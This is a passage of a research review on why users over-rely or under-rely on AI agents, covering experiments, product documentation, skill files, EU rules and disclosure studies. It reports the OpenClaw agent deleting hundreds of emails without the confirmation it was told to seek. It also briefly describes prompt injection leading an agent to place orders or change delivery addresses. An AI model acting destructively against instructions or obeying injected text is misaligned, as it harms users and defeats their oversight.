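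In another experiment, participants chose 60 times whether to give a problem to a person or to the AI, and saw after each choice whether it had succeeded. The AI solved 66% of both the easy and the hard problems, while people solved 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones. The best policy was therefore to use the AI only for the hard problems. But 34% of participants who had used a human-like version of the AI ended up choosing it for everything, which lowered their accuracy on the easy problems by 12 percentage points.

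This experiment is the clearest evidence that mistaken beliefs can cause over-reliance on their own, without laziness. Participants never had to solve a problem themselves, so giving the easy ones to the AI saved them no effort. The experiment was small, with 117 people across two versions of the AI, and Dreyfuss and Raux chose problems that made over-use likely. The results therefore show that projection can mislead people, but not how often this happens in ordinary use.

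Projection can also put people off a good system. Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents mistakes made by a parenting-advice chatbot. For example, when a parent asks which car seat to buy, the chatbot explains where to install one, or it discusses baby food. Neither answer helps, but no sensible person would respond by discussing baby food. Among parents who saw the stranger kind of mistake, 39% later chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 49% of those who saw more understandable mistakes.

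More recent evidence is less favourable to the idea. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) had 577 people use an AI to generate diagrams, and planted errors in 10%, 30% or 50% of either the easier or the harder ones. People used the AI less when they saw more errors. Projection predicts that errors on easy diagrams would reduce use more than errors on hard ones, but they did not do so significantly. People may by then have grown used to AI failing at simple things, or they may care less about the difference when drawing diagrams than when solving mathematics problems.

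People also project their preferences onto AI. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants predicted which decisions GPT-4o would make on a person's behalf. Their predictions were much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. Users who project their preferences onto an agent could leave out instructions that seem too obvious to mention. The journalist who wanted cheap eggs may have assumed, as he could have with a human assistant, that Operator would check with him before buying any.

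### Human-like presentation

Dreyfuss and Raux also tested whether an AI's appearance affects projection. The human-like version had a name and typed out its answers letter by letter, and the instructions described it as an active helper. Other participants used a version without these features, called a "black box". Of those participants, 15% ended up using the AI for everything, compared with 34% of those with the human-like version, and 73% found the best policy, compared with 55%. Both versions had the same success rates, so the presentation alone must have affected how well people learned from what they saw.

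A name and a typing effect are easy to remove, but fluent language may have a similar influence, and an agent can hardly do without it. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) compare the effect to seeing faces in clouds. Until recently, only people could hold a varied conversation, so readers tend to perceive a human-like mind behind any text that reads like one side of a conversation. They argue that knowing the text came from a computer may not prevent this.

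Human-like descriptions of AI seem to matter less. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) measured the opinions of 815 people before and after they read articles about AI. Some read, for instance, that nobody understands how language models "think", while others read a version without such words. The wording had little or no effect on their views about who is responsible for harm, whether AI will replace workers or how well safety tests work. Articles warning of catastrophe changed readers' views, so the method could detect a shift. Nobody in this study used an AI system or decided what to delegate, so the result is compatible with the black-box experiment.

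A human-like character can also make two separate systems look like one. *The Agent Is Not Your Driver* (Hardin, 2026) discusses the talking assistants that carmakers such as NIO, Mercedes-Benz and MINI already offer, mostly for entertainment and information. Designers often present such an assistant as the car itself, although a different system does the driving. A passenger who asks why the car braked may get a confident explanation from a program that, like the passenger, could only observe the car's behavior.

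Hardin worries mainly that passengers will feel betrayed when they discover the separation, but it also affects reliance, because someone who thinks the assistant is the driver may judge the driving by the quality of the conversation. One remedy would be to give passengers separate assistants for driving and entertainment. Hardin cites an experiment in which this made no significant difference to trust, but the assistants in that experiment had voices without a human-like appearance. He suggests telling some passengers about the separation during a drive and measuring how their trust changes. His paper presents no new data, so it identifies a plausible source of mistaken beliefs without showing how common they are.

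### How new users guess what an agent can do

Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, reviewed how companies market agents and then watched 31 people try to use two, OpenAI's Operator and Manus. Both can browse the web and control a computer. Most participants often used chatbots, but none had used an agent. Each attempted two of three tasks: planning a holiday, making slides for a talk, and deciding how to spend $2,000 on personal or professional development. They described their thinking as they worked.

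Participants mostly guessed at what the agents could do. Some thought they had to break a task into steps, so they typed only the first step, and the agent treated it as the whole task. Others wrote very detailed instructions because they feared a poor first prompt would set off a lot of useless work. Shome and colleagues call this uncertainty "prompt gambling". One participant underestimated the agent and expected to have to supply the source material for slides, but the agent did the research and produced slides that the participant said would have taken weeks.

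Even Operator's simple requests for help caused confusion. It had no slide-making function of its own, so it tried to use Google Slides and asked users to take over and sign in. One participant thought it was asking them to make the slides and complained, "You're throwing the job back at me."

Fourteen of the 31 participants ran into at least one operational error, such as a website detecting a bot and blocking the agent. Operator generally froze without an error message, and many users did not notice that anything had failed. Others blamed the website, their computer's security settings or themselves, so they had no reason to think less of the agent. Biswas and colleagues' participants saw the correct answer after every round and still updated slowly. Users of real agents often get no such feedback, so they may learn even more slowly.

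Shome and colleagues assigned the tasks after checking that the agents could do them. Their study therefore shows how new users form beliefs about an agent's scope, but not which tasks they would have chosen to delegate. Some participants were also cautious. One said they would first plan a trip by hand and then compare their plan with the agent's.

### When success in a test misleads an expert

Experts make similar mistakes, so inexperience can't be the whole explanation. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment and safety research at Meta, gave an autonomous agent called OpenClaw access to her email. Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, reports that she had first tested it on a small "toy" inbox. She told it to confirm before acting, but it began deleting emails without asking. She could not stop it from her phone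 and had to run to her computer. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails.

In Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue called her error a "rookie mistake" and said she had become overconfident because the same workflow had worked on the toy inbox for weeks. According to Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*, she believes the larger inbox triggered compaction, which shortens the record of a long session to fit the amount of text the model can handle. Compaction can drop an instruction that the user gave at the start.

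If she is right, no number of runs on the toy inbox would have revealed the problem, because it arises only when there is too much text. Each success was good evidence about small inboxes, but it also made her more confident about large ones, where the agent was no safer than before. She was not slow to learn from the results, but they came from an easier version of the task.

Yue presumably also wanted to save effort, since OpenClaw's developers promise to save users time and the first thing its website advertises is clearing an inbox. But she had asked the agent to check with her, which suggests that she was willing to spend some effort on supervision and thought a safeguard was in place. Her account points to a mistaken belief, though it is one person's explanation given afterward.

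### When saving effort is a good reason

Saving effort can justify using an agent that is less accurate than its user. In the example with ten tasks, a Bayesian user would estimate the agent's accuracy at 0.65 and could achieve 0.70 alone. If each error wastes 120 minutes, using the agent loses 0.05 × 120 = 6 minutes per task on average, so this user should still delegate whenever doing so saves more than 6 minutes. An observer who saw them delegate a ten-minute task could not tell whether their estimate of its accuracy was stuck at 0.725 or they had updated correctly and wanted to save time.

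The evidence about effort is less direct. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* describes two experiments in which about 500 people solved logic problems from the American law school admission test, half of them with ChatGPT. Most of the ChatGPT users rarely prompted it more than once per question. They also overestimated how well they had done, although the researchers had promised extra pay for an accurate assessment. They may have stopped after one prompt to save effort, or because they believed the first answer was correct.

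People can also misjudge how much effort they save. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Becker and colleagues of experienced software developers. The developers predicted that AI tools would speed them up by 24%. The tools slowed them down by 19%, but afterwards the developers still believed they had worked about 20% faster. AI tools have improved a great deal since then, so the slowdown is weak evidence about current agents. The developers' misjudgement is more relevant because it shows that people can delegate work to save time and not notice when they save none.

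Mistaken beliefs are therefore the better-supported cause of over-reliance, mainly because Dreyfuss and Raux found over-reliance where delegation saved participants no work. But this partly reflects what researchers have tested. Few have varied how much effort delegation saves, and none of the experiments described here varied both that effort and what users know about the agent.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

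Such an experiment would be fairly simple. Researchers could use a task that people get right 70% of the time and an agent gets right 50% of the time, and pay participants £1 for each success. Participants would first see the agent do well at an easier task, so that they overestimated it at the start. Half would then learn its true success rate on the new task. The researchers would also vary whether the task took one or five minutes by hand, and let participants leave as soon as they had finished, so that they kept any time they saved.

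The table shows what each option is worth to a participant who values their time at 10 pence a minute.

| Option | One-minute task | Five-minute task |
|---|---|---|
| Do it by hand | 60p | 20p |
| Delegate, knowing that the agent succeeds 50% of the time | 50p | 50p |
| Delegate, believing that the agent succeeds 80% of the time | 80p | 80p |

Delegating the five-minute task is sensible whether or not participants know the agent's success rate, so the one-minute task is more informative. If mistaken beliefs cause over-reliance, uninformed participants will delegate the one-minute task and informed participants will do it by hand. If both groups do the one-minute task by hand and delegate the five-minute task, saving effort is the better explanation. If informed participants delegate even the one-minute task, they may value their time at more than 20 pence a minute. The researchers could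 test this by raising the payment for success.

The researchers would also need to ask participants to estimate the agent's success rate after telling them the true figure. Stated beliefs often stayed the same in Biswas and colleagues' data, so some participants might read the figure and keep their old estimate. Without this check, the researchers would mistake them for people who knew the risk and accepted it.

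People who dread a tedious job may also persuade themselves that the agent can do it. To test this, the researchers could ask some uninformed participants to estimate the agent's ability before revealing how long the task takes by hand, and ask others afterwards. If people who know they face five minutes of work give higher estimates, part of the mistaken belief comes from the wish to avoid the work.

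## What documentation and marketing tell users about an agent's limits

In the experiment proposed above, researchers tell participants the agent's true success rate. Outside a laboratory, users depend on what the developer publishes, which is spread across sources with different readers.

| Place | Who is most likely to see it | What it can tell them about limits |
|---|---|---|
| Product name | Everyone, including people who read nothing else | Only a broad hint of what the product does |
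| Launch page | People deciding whether to try the agent | Mostly successes, sometimes with warnings |
| Example tasks on the start screen | Users about to type their first request | Some tasks that are in scope, but not where the scope ends |
| Help page | Users who have a problem or want to change a setting | Precautions, known risks and missing features |
| System card (a developer's report on its tests) | Researchers, regulators, journalists and corporate buyers | Test results, often for the model and not the whole agent |
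| Skill file (instructions that add an ability to an agent) | People choosing which abilities to add | Whatever its author thought to include |

### Advertised uses and example tasks

Before their user study, Shome and colleagues reviewed 102 products that companies market to the general public as AI agents. They found the products through web searches and directories such as Product Hunt, and sorted the advertised uses into three overlapping categories. "Orchestration" means operating other software for the user, "creation" means producing things like slides or websites, and "insight" means research and recommendations.

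The review recorded what each company claimed and deliberately kept products that might not be agents in any technical sense, including some that mainly make recommendations. A buyer therefore learns very little from the word "agent" on a product page, since the product might suggest a holiday or take control of a computer to book one. The review didn't measure how often marketing mentions or omits limits.

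Example tasks are more informative. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) suggested asking the agent to "plan and buy ingredients to make Japanese breakfast for four", or to analyse three competitors and turn the results into slides. Operator's start screen had a grid of such examples. Example tasks help people who underestimate an agent, like the participant who expected to supply all the material for a slide deck.

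Marketing examples are a poor guide to how often an agent fails, because the company picks them. Suppose a company tries 50 tasks and advertises ten that went well. An agent with a 95% success rate would complete about 47 or 48 of the tasks, and one with a 60% success rate would complete about 30, so the company could find ten good examples with either agent. Impressive examples may even increase over-reliance if users infer that an agent that manages a hard task can also manage easier ones, as work by Vafa and colleagues suggests they might.

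### Names that suggest more than the system does

A product name alone can mislead people, as carmakers have found with driver assistance. In 2019 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by American insurers, surveyed more than 2,000 drivers about five systems that all required the driver's attention, giving them the systems' names but not the makers. Of those asked about "Autopilot", Tesla's system, 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the others. The survey measured first impressions, not how owners drive. California's Department of Motor Vehicles also treated the name as a problem, and in December 2025 it adopted a judge's ruling that Tesla's marketing was misleading. It dropped the judge's proposed 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences in February 2026, after Tesla stopped using "Autopilot" to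 market its cars in the state. The agent names "Operator" and "Cowork" suggest a human worker, but it would take a similar survey to show whether they change what people expect.

### One agent's launch page and help page

Google's Gemini Tasks illustrates the gap between promotion and advice. *Put Gemini to work for you* (Woodward, 2026) announced in November 2026 that the agent was now free in six countries. Newsroom America's *Google's Gemini Can Now Book Appointments, Pay Bills and Order Groceries* (2026) summarises Woodward's examples: Gemini phoned two car dealerships at once and booked a service in under five minutes, traced a $389 electricity bill to a heat pump, and bought a charger with a discount code that saved $10. The agent can use a person's emails, files, passwords and payment cards.

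Google gives more cautious advice in its help page *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks & workflows in Gemini Apps*. It tells users not to type payment details into the conversation, and to avoid tasks involving information or actions they find sensitive, because Gemini "is still learning and can make mistakes". (The page uses the product's earlier name. Google renamed Spark in October, according to *Gemini can now handle task requests for free* (Steele, 2026).)

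Someone who reads both pages can't tell whether having the agent go through old electricity bills is a recommended use or one to avoid. The pages don't strictly contradict each other, since checking out through Google Pay keeps card numbers out of the conversation and people differ in what they find sensitive. Users also can't learn from "can make mistakes" how often the agent fails, because the phrase would be true whether it failed at one task in a hundred or at half of them.

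The launch also included a more useful kind of limit, a spending cap that users set in advance. With a $50 cap, a mistaken purchase costs at most $50, however unreliable the agent is. The cap doesn't protect against a badly worded email or an appointment on the wrong day.

Google's *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps* is more specific. It warns that hidden instructions in an app or message, known as prompt injection, could make the agent place an order without confirmation or change the delivery address. A user who reads this at least knows to check the address.

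Companies can put warnings in a launch announcement as well as on a help page. Anthropic warned about prompt injection in its announcement of Claude Cowork, as Fortune (2026) reported, and advised users to take precautions, especially while learning how the agent works. It also has a separate help page, *Use Claude Cowork safely*.

### What developers publish about their tests

The broadest survey of agent documentation is the AI Agent Index. In its latest edition, *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for 45 pieces of public information about each of 30 prominent general-purpose agents, as of 31 December 2025.

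Of the resulting 1,350 entries, 227 were empty. Most of these were among the eight entries per agent on safety, evaluation and social impact, where 135 of 240 (56%) were empty, compared with about 8% of all the others. In this group, the share of empty entries was highest for business agents (66%), followed by agents that operate a web browser (60%) and those built into chat products (44%). Claude Code was the only agent with all eight entries filled. Manus, one of the two agents that Shome and colleagues gave their participants, had one filled.

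According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, 13 of the 30 agents had the highest levels of autonomy, but developers disclosed safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Other developers may rely on tests of the underlying model, but an agent's behaviour also depends on its tools, memory and permissions, so users couldn't learn from even the best model test whether the product asks for confirmation before making a payment.

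Products differ a great deal in whether they ask for approval before acting. ChatGPT Agent asked before sensitive steps such as checkout, while Perplexity's Comet browser worked on its own once given a task. Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation, outside testing or benchmark results for Comet as an agent. They also point out that the same chat box can now lead to anything from a plain answer to autonomous action on the web, so users may not expect a request to have real consequences.

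The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* summarises the Index as showing that developers share plenty about what agents can do but withhold evidence about safety. But only nine of the 30 agents came with capability benchmark results, so much of what developers share about capabilities must be descriptions of features, not measurements of how well they work. Amershi and colleagues found the same pattern in 2019.

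An empty entry shows only that Staufer and colleagues found no public information. The company may have run tests and kept the results private, and only four of the 30 developers sent substantive comments when asked to correct their entries. A developer could also complete all eight entries, which cover matters such as outside testing and whether the agent runs in a sealed-off environment, without telling users how often its agent books the wrong flight.

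Missing evidence can also cause under-reliance. Hed Kovetz, a cybersecurity expert interviewed in CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?*, would love help with his administrative work. But he won't give agents such as Meta's Muse or OpenAI's Dots access to his email or bank details, partly because they might go beyond what he told them to do. If one of these agents does stay within its instructions, its developer would need to publish good evidence of this to persuade someone like him.

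### Skill files

Individuals, as well as companies, describe what agents can do. Anyone can write a skill, a package of instructions that an agent loads when it needs them, and publish it for others to install. The agent follows the instructions in the skill's main file, SKILL.md, and people read the same file to decide whether the skill suits their task.

Wen (2026), in *Toward User Comprehension Supports for LLM Agent Skill Specifications*, examined 878 skill specification files for cybersecurity, a field where users may install a skill because they can't do or check the work themselves. A program searched each file for signs of four kinds of information that help readers know what to expect.

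| Information | Question it answers | Files with signs of it |
|---|---|---|
| Operational basis | What inputs, tools or evidence does the skill need? | 92.1% |
| Output contract | What will it produce? | 63.0% |
| Boundary disclosure | What does it not cover? | 51.4% |
| Example demonstration | What does a sample task or result look like? | 19.0% |
| All four | | 2.3% |

The last figure is lower than the others suggest. If the four kinds of information were independent, about 5.7% of the files would contain all four (0.921 × 0.630 × 0.514 × 0.190). Only 20 of the 167 files with an example also had the other three. Authors may treat an example as a substitute for a full description, or the five collections that Wen drew on may follow different templates.

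These percentages come from a search for words and headings, which doesn't measure understanding. A file passed the boundary test if it contained a phrase such as "does not", even if the sentence had nothing to do with limits. The search could also miss a limit that was worded unusually. Wen didn't check the program's results by hand and calls the figures approximate.

To see how much a missing example matters, Wen tried to set up a simple first test for each of six skills for spotting suspicious network traffic, working from the skill's description. One description included a sample of the expected output, which was enough to design the test. For the other five, Wen had to read the program code, which most users of an agent can't do, to find details such as the command to run, the format of the input or the fields in the report. Six skills are too few for a general conclusion, and the skill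 with the example wasn't necessarily more accurate. Wen also warns that an example can mislead, because its author may choose one that makes the skill look broader than it is.

### What European law requires

Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems to supply instructions for use that cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, circumstances that could make it less accurate, foreseeable misuse that could create risks, and how people should oversee it. If developers followed these rules for every agent, users would get much of the information that supporters of disclosure want them to have.

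The Act's rules apply to high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, which normally leaves out ordinary shopping or travel booking. The instructions are also written for "deployers", mainly organisations that use a system in their work. The Act excludes people who use a system for personal purposes from this term.

Article 13 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves the date to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

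Two other duties already apply, though neither requires providers to tell users an agent's success rate. Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models have had to explain their models' capabilities and limitations to companies that build products on them. Since August 2026, providers have also had to make sure that people dealing directly with an AI know that it is one, unless this is obvious. At the end of 2025, Staufer and colleagues found that 21 of the 30 agents had no documented default of telling people they were dealing with an AI.

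### Reporting reliability as well as accuracy

A published success rate would be an improvement, but two agents with the same rate can be very different to work with. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) propose twelve further measures, including several for consistency and predictability.

To measure how consistent an agent's results are, they run it on the same task five times. If it succeeds in a share p of the attempts, its score for that task is

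(2p − 1)².

An agent's consistency score on a task is 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Its overall score is the average across all tasks. Because an agent that always fails also scores 1, consistency is useful only alongside accuracy.

Suppose agents A and B both succeed 80% of the time on a set of ten tasks. A always completes eight of them and always fails at the other two, so its consistency is 1. B has an 80% chance of success on every task, so its consistency is 0.36. With the time figures used earlier, a user who knows which two tasks A fails can do those by hand, delegate the other eight without checking, and save 80 minutes. B's user saves the most time by checking everything, but that is only 3.2 minutes per task, or 32 minutes in total. A user can learn which two tasks A fails by having it attempt each task once.

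Predictability concerns whether an agent's stated confidence is informative. One measure is calibration, which here means that an agent claiming 80% confidence is right 80% of the time. If B claimed 80% confidence after every task, it would be perfectly calibrated, but its user still wouldn't know which results to check. Another measure, discrimination, is whether an agent is more confident when it has succeeded than when it has failed. If B's confidence separated its successes from its failures perfectly, its user could accept the eight good results, redo the other two by hand, and save 80 minutes, as with A. But Rabanser and colleagues asked agents for their confidence only after each task was finished, which is too late if the agent has already sent a payment.

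The researchers tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 26 customer-service tasks and 165 general tasks such as web research. Reliability improved much less than accuracy. Consistency remained low, and many models did worse when the same request was reworded, which matters for users who have to guess how to phrase a request. Calibration improved noticeably. Discrimination generally improved on the customer-service tasks but not on the general ones. These scores describe models in the researchers' own set-up, so Google, for example, would have to test Gemini Tasks itself before publishing such scores for its users.

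Readers would also need to know how good the evidence for a safeguard is. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) rates agents from 0 to 7 "stripes" and separately records whether a developer has only described a safeguard or shown it working. It rated 30 public agents using only code and documentation, and its rules allow no more than two stripes without evidence from actual runs. The ratings aren't ready for consumers, since only 11 of 22 stayed the same when the AI judges saw different evidence about the same agent. But developers could easily note on a help page whether a safeguard has been shown working or only described.

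The table applies these ideas to an imaginary travel agent with invented figures.

| Topic | Vague disclosure | More useful disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | "Plans your whole trip" | Books flights and hotels, but not visas or group travel |
| Success rate | "Can make mistakes" | Gets 99% of simple bookings right, and 60% of trips with several stops |
| Consistency | None | A booking that fails once will usually fail again |
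| Confidence | "Double-check important details" | Bookings marked "unsure" are wrong four times in ten, and others once in a hundred |
| Irreversible steps | "You stay in control" | Asks before paying, but not before cancelling a refundable booking |
| Evidence | "Rigorously tested" | An outside tester ran 500 bookings on the October version |

All of this would fit on a help page, but a start screen has room for perhaps one line. The success rate for trips with several stops would be a good choice because the 60% in the earlier booking example is too low to make delegating worthwhile.

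## Whether telling users about limits changes what they delegate

Someone planning a trip with several stops who reads about the agent's limits on the start screen might expect less of it, be less annoyed when a booking goes wrong, or make the booking by hand. Disclosure prevents over-reliance only if it changes what people delegate or how carefully they check the results, but many experiments have measured expectations or satisfaction instead.

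Users' beliefs about an agent can change a lot without changing their behaviour. With the costs used earlier, someone whose estimate of an agent's success rate drops from 90% to 70% should still delegate every task and check the result. How much beliefs affect delegation also depends on the task. Biswas and colleagues found that beliefs about the AI's accuracy had the most effect for grammar and the least for questions about pictures, where participants already delegated a lot.

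### Preparing people for an imperfect assistant

An early experiment on disclosure used an email assistant that highlighted meeting requests and offered to add them to the user's calendar. In *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?*, Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019) found in pretests that people expected the assistant to be about 75% accurate, so they set its accuracy at 50% to ensure it would disappoint. They tried three ways of preparing people. The first was a gauge showing the 50% figure. The second was four example sentences showing how the assistant had classified each one, including an apparent mistake. The third was a slider that let people choose between fewer detections, with some requests missed, and more detections, with some false alarms.

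In their first experiment, participants who didn't see the gauge expected 79% accuracy on average. Those who saw it expected 68%, even though they had just read that the true figure was 50%, so the gauge removed only about 40% of the overestimate. With the costs in the booking example, both groups would still delegate and check, although at 50% accuracy they should do the work by hand.

In the second experiment, 325 people handled 20 emails with one of two versions of the assistant. Both were 50% accurate, so a single accuracy figure would not have distinguished them, but one mostly missed meeting requests and the other mostly raised false alarms. Participants rated the version that missed requests 57% accurate and the one that raised false alarms 71% accurate, probably because ignoring a false alarm is easier than spotting a missed request and scheduling the meeting by hand.

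Preparing people helped only with the version that missed requests. People who had seen the gauge, the examples or the slider scored 5.23 out of 7 on acceptance, which covered whether they would use and recommend the assistant, compared with 4.56 for people who had seen none of them. They were also more satisfied (4.43 compared with 3.86), but they handled the emails no faster and no more accurately.

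The slider had the clearest effect on acceptance, even though moving it apparently changed nothing, because the researchers had already assigned the versions at random. Only 18 people were in that group, but the result suggests that people can become more tolerant of a system without learning anything about it. That does little harm when a mistake is a stray highlight, but it would be more worrying if the assistant sent the invitations itself.

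### Showing people how a model fails

In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed 418 British adults 15 predictions by a program that judges from a photograph whether a skin lesion is a melanoma. Beforehand, one group saw no example predictions, a second saw two confident examples, a third saw two unconfident ones, and a fourth saw one of each. A fifth group saw one of each and also learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph can greatly change the prediction.

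People who learned about this weakness trusted the predictions more than people who saw no examples (73 versus 67 on a 100-point scale). They also estimated the program's accuracy about 6 points higher. The fairest comparison is with the group that saw one example of each kind without hearing about the weakness, and that difference was not significant. The extra trust may therefore have come from seeing examples rather than from learning about the weakness. Still, learning about a serious flaw did not make people noticeably more cautious.

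Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than the introduction. They measured calibration as the distance between a participant's rating and the program's performance, either on the cases that person saw or overall. The set of cases explained about 31% of the variation in calibration, and the introduction added about 3%. Part of this difference comes from the measure, because the program did better on some sets than others, so the distances would differ even if everyone gave the same rating. For the raw trust ratings, the figures were 6.4% for the cases and 5.4% for the introduction. Participants never learned which predictions were right and never had to act on one, so the experiment measured beliefs and not reliance.

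### Confidence labels on individual answers

A statement about one answer is more useful than a general description, provided it is accurate. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles. After answering each puzzle, participants saw a simulated AI's answer, labelled as high, medium or low confidence, and could change their own. The AI was right on ten puzzles. The label was accurate on eight puzzles (high confidence in a right answer or low confidence in a wrong one), misleading on seven, and medium on five.

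The AI's advice raised participants' accuracy by 20 percentage points where the label was a good guide, but by only 2 points where it was misleading. When the AI gave a right answer with low confidence, more people kept a wrong answer than switched to the right one. When the AI was wrong, people abandoned correct answers more often if its confidence was high than if it was low.

Every participant saw both good and misleading labels from the same AI, without being told which were which. The result therefore mainly shows that people follow confidence labels, including misleading ones. Some of the difference may also come from the puzzles themselves, since each puzzle had the same label for everyone.

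Misleading labels can make using an agent slower than working without one. With perfect labels, agent B from the previous section would save its user 80 minutes over ten tasks. If B instead marks one of its eight successes as unsure and one of its two failures as confident, a user who follows the labels loses 120 minutes to the uncaught error and ends up 40 minutes worse off than without the agent.

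Users' ratings may not push developers to label confidence honestly. In Fregosi and colleagues' study, participants rated the usefulness of high-confidence advice at 2.48 out of 4 on average, compared with 1.87 for low-confidence advice. The difference was much smaller between advice whose label was a good guide (2.21) and advice whose label was not (2.09).

Expressions of doubt can also encourage people to check an agent's output. *Keeping Agents Honest* (Asisof, Sou and Nißen, 2026) examined cues such as "I'm not sure…" and how people verify what an agent produces, in an online experiment with 196 people and a field study with 145. The cues had positive effects on user experience. Users who checked the agent's own explanation reported less trust and reliance than those who checked its sources, but found the process more seamless.

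Relying less on an assistant is an improvement only when its output is wrong, and a user who has confirmed an answer at its source has good reason to rely on it. Actions are harder to check this way. A user can look up a flight time on the airline's website, but can't look up whether the agent should have sent an email.

### Raising doubts when trust is high

Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, tested whether an assistant should adjust its help to how much its user trusts it. Lay people answered school science questions and doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms, both with advice from a simulated AI. After each of 30 problems, participants learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

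Doctors' trust in the AI predicted their mistakes. When the AI disagreed with them and was wrong, they accepted its diagnosis 26% of the time if their trust was high and 8% if it was lower. When it disagreed and was right, they rejected its diagnosis 68% of the time if their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

Srinivasan and Thomason then had the AI add reasons supporting its answer when users rated their trust below 5, and reasons the answer might be wrong when they rated it above 8. Their best-known result is a reduction of up to 38% in inappropriate reliance, which is the sum of the over-reliance and under-reliance rates. That reduction came from giving supporting reasons to people with low trust, whose typical mistake was to reject good advice. The more relevant result for over-reliance is the 10–23% reduction from raising doubts with people whose trust was high.

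Raising doubts with every answer helped less. When the AI was overconfident, doing so left highly trusting people worse off than if they had seen no doubts. A ten-second pause before highly trusting people could respond also reduced inappropriate reliance, so slowing down may account for some of the benefit. In a further test with a real language model, Llama 3.1, over-reliance among highly trusting people was 42% with adapted help and 56% without it.

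Each of these groups had only 20 or 30 people, and the method would be hard to use in a product. Participants rated their trust after every problem, which few users would tolerate, and Srinivasan and Thomason had little success predicting the ratings from the interaction record. They acknowledge that high trust may be reasonable when the AI is much better at the task than the user.

### General and specific warnings

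Most chatbots show the same warning with every answer. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed research on how people respond to false information from AI and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one trial it cites, by Kıyak and colleagues, the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students used ChatGPT's diagnostic advice.

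A general warning doesn't identify the risky task. The table shows how much time different responses to a warning would save in the earlier booking example, where the agent is much less reliable on the one booking in ten that is unusual.

| What the user does | Minutes saved per 100 bookings |
|---|---|
| Delegates everything without checking | 412 |
| Delegates everything and checks it | 682 |
| Delegates routine bookings without checking and makes unusual ones by hand | 792 |
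| Makes every booking by hand | 0 |

A general warning helps if it persuades people to check everything, but it does harm if it stops them from using the agent. To save the full 792 minutes, users need to know which bookings are risky. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), 400 people solved reasoning and estimation problems with advice from a language model. According to Blanchard and colleagues, three measures, including a disclaimer that stayed on the screen, reduced over-reliance in at least some cases but generally failed to make people better at telling good advice from bad.

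In the booking example, users who see a warning with every booking also learn that they can usually ignore it, because an error follows only about 5% of the time. If the warning appears only with unusual bookings, an error follows it 40% of the time.

Telling users about an AI's limits can also raise their trust. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, surveyed 52 people about short passages of advice and information, and some took a disclaimer as a sign that the AI was honest and aware of its limits. In a study of people supervising an agent, discussed later, security warnings often raised trust too. This response is partly reasonable, because admitting a weakness is some evidence that a developer is honest, but an honest developer can still make an agent that makes mistakes, such as booking the wrong flight.

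Todkar's survey is weak evidence of how common this response is, but it shows why researchers shouldn't rely on asking people whether a warning affected them. Respondents who saw no disclaimer rated the disclaimer's influence at 3.12 out of 5 on average, almost as high as the 3.26 from those who saw one in a banner at the top.

The best evidence in favour of general warnings comes from research on persuasion. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had 3,208 Americans discuss politics with a language model that was trying to change their minds. Some first read that such models can make mistakes, have motives of their own and present information selectively. Warnings roughly halved how much people's attitudes changed, without significantly reducing their trust in AI in general. In one of the two experiments, some participants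 also learned which position the model would argue for, and this more specific warning worked no better than the general one.

A general warning can therefore work if people read it just before the conversation it applies to. But every model in these experiments was trying to persuade, so more scepticism was always appropriate. Participants never had to tell a risky conversation from a safe one, which an agent's users must do. Blanchard and colleagues cite a more relevant study by Cabrera and colleagues, in which descriptions of where an AI tends to fail helped people find its errors in three kinds of task. A specific warning shown just before the user delegates could do the same for an agent, for example by stating that it gets four in ten multi-stop trips wrong.

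### From advice to action

The table lists what the main experiments measured. None of the measures is a decision about whether to hand over a task.

| Experiment | Beliefs | Satisfaction | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kocielnik and colleagues | Expected accuracy | Satisfaction and acceptance | Speed and accuracy in handling emails |
| Ventura and colleagues | Trust and estimated accuracy | None | None |
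| Fregosi and colleagues | Confidence in own answer | Usefulness of the advice | Accepting or rejecting advice |
| Srinivasan and Thomason | Trust | None | Accepting or rejecting advice |
| Asisof and colleagues | Trust | User experience | Verification and reported reliance |

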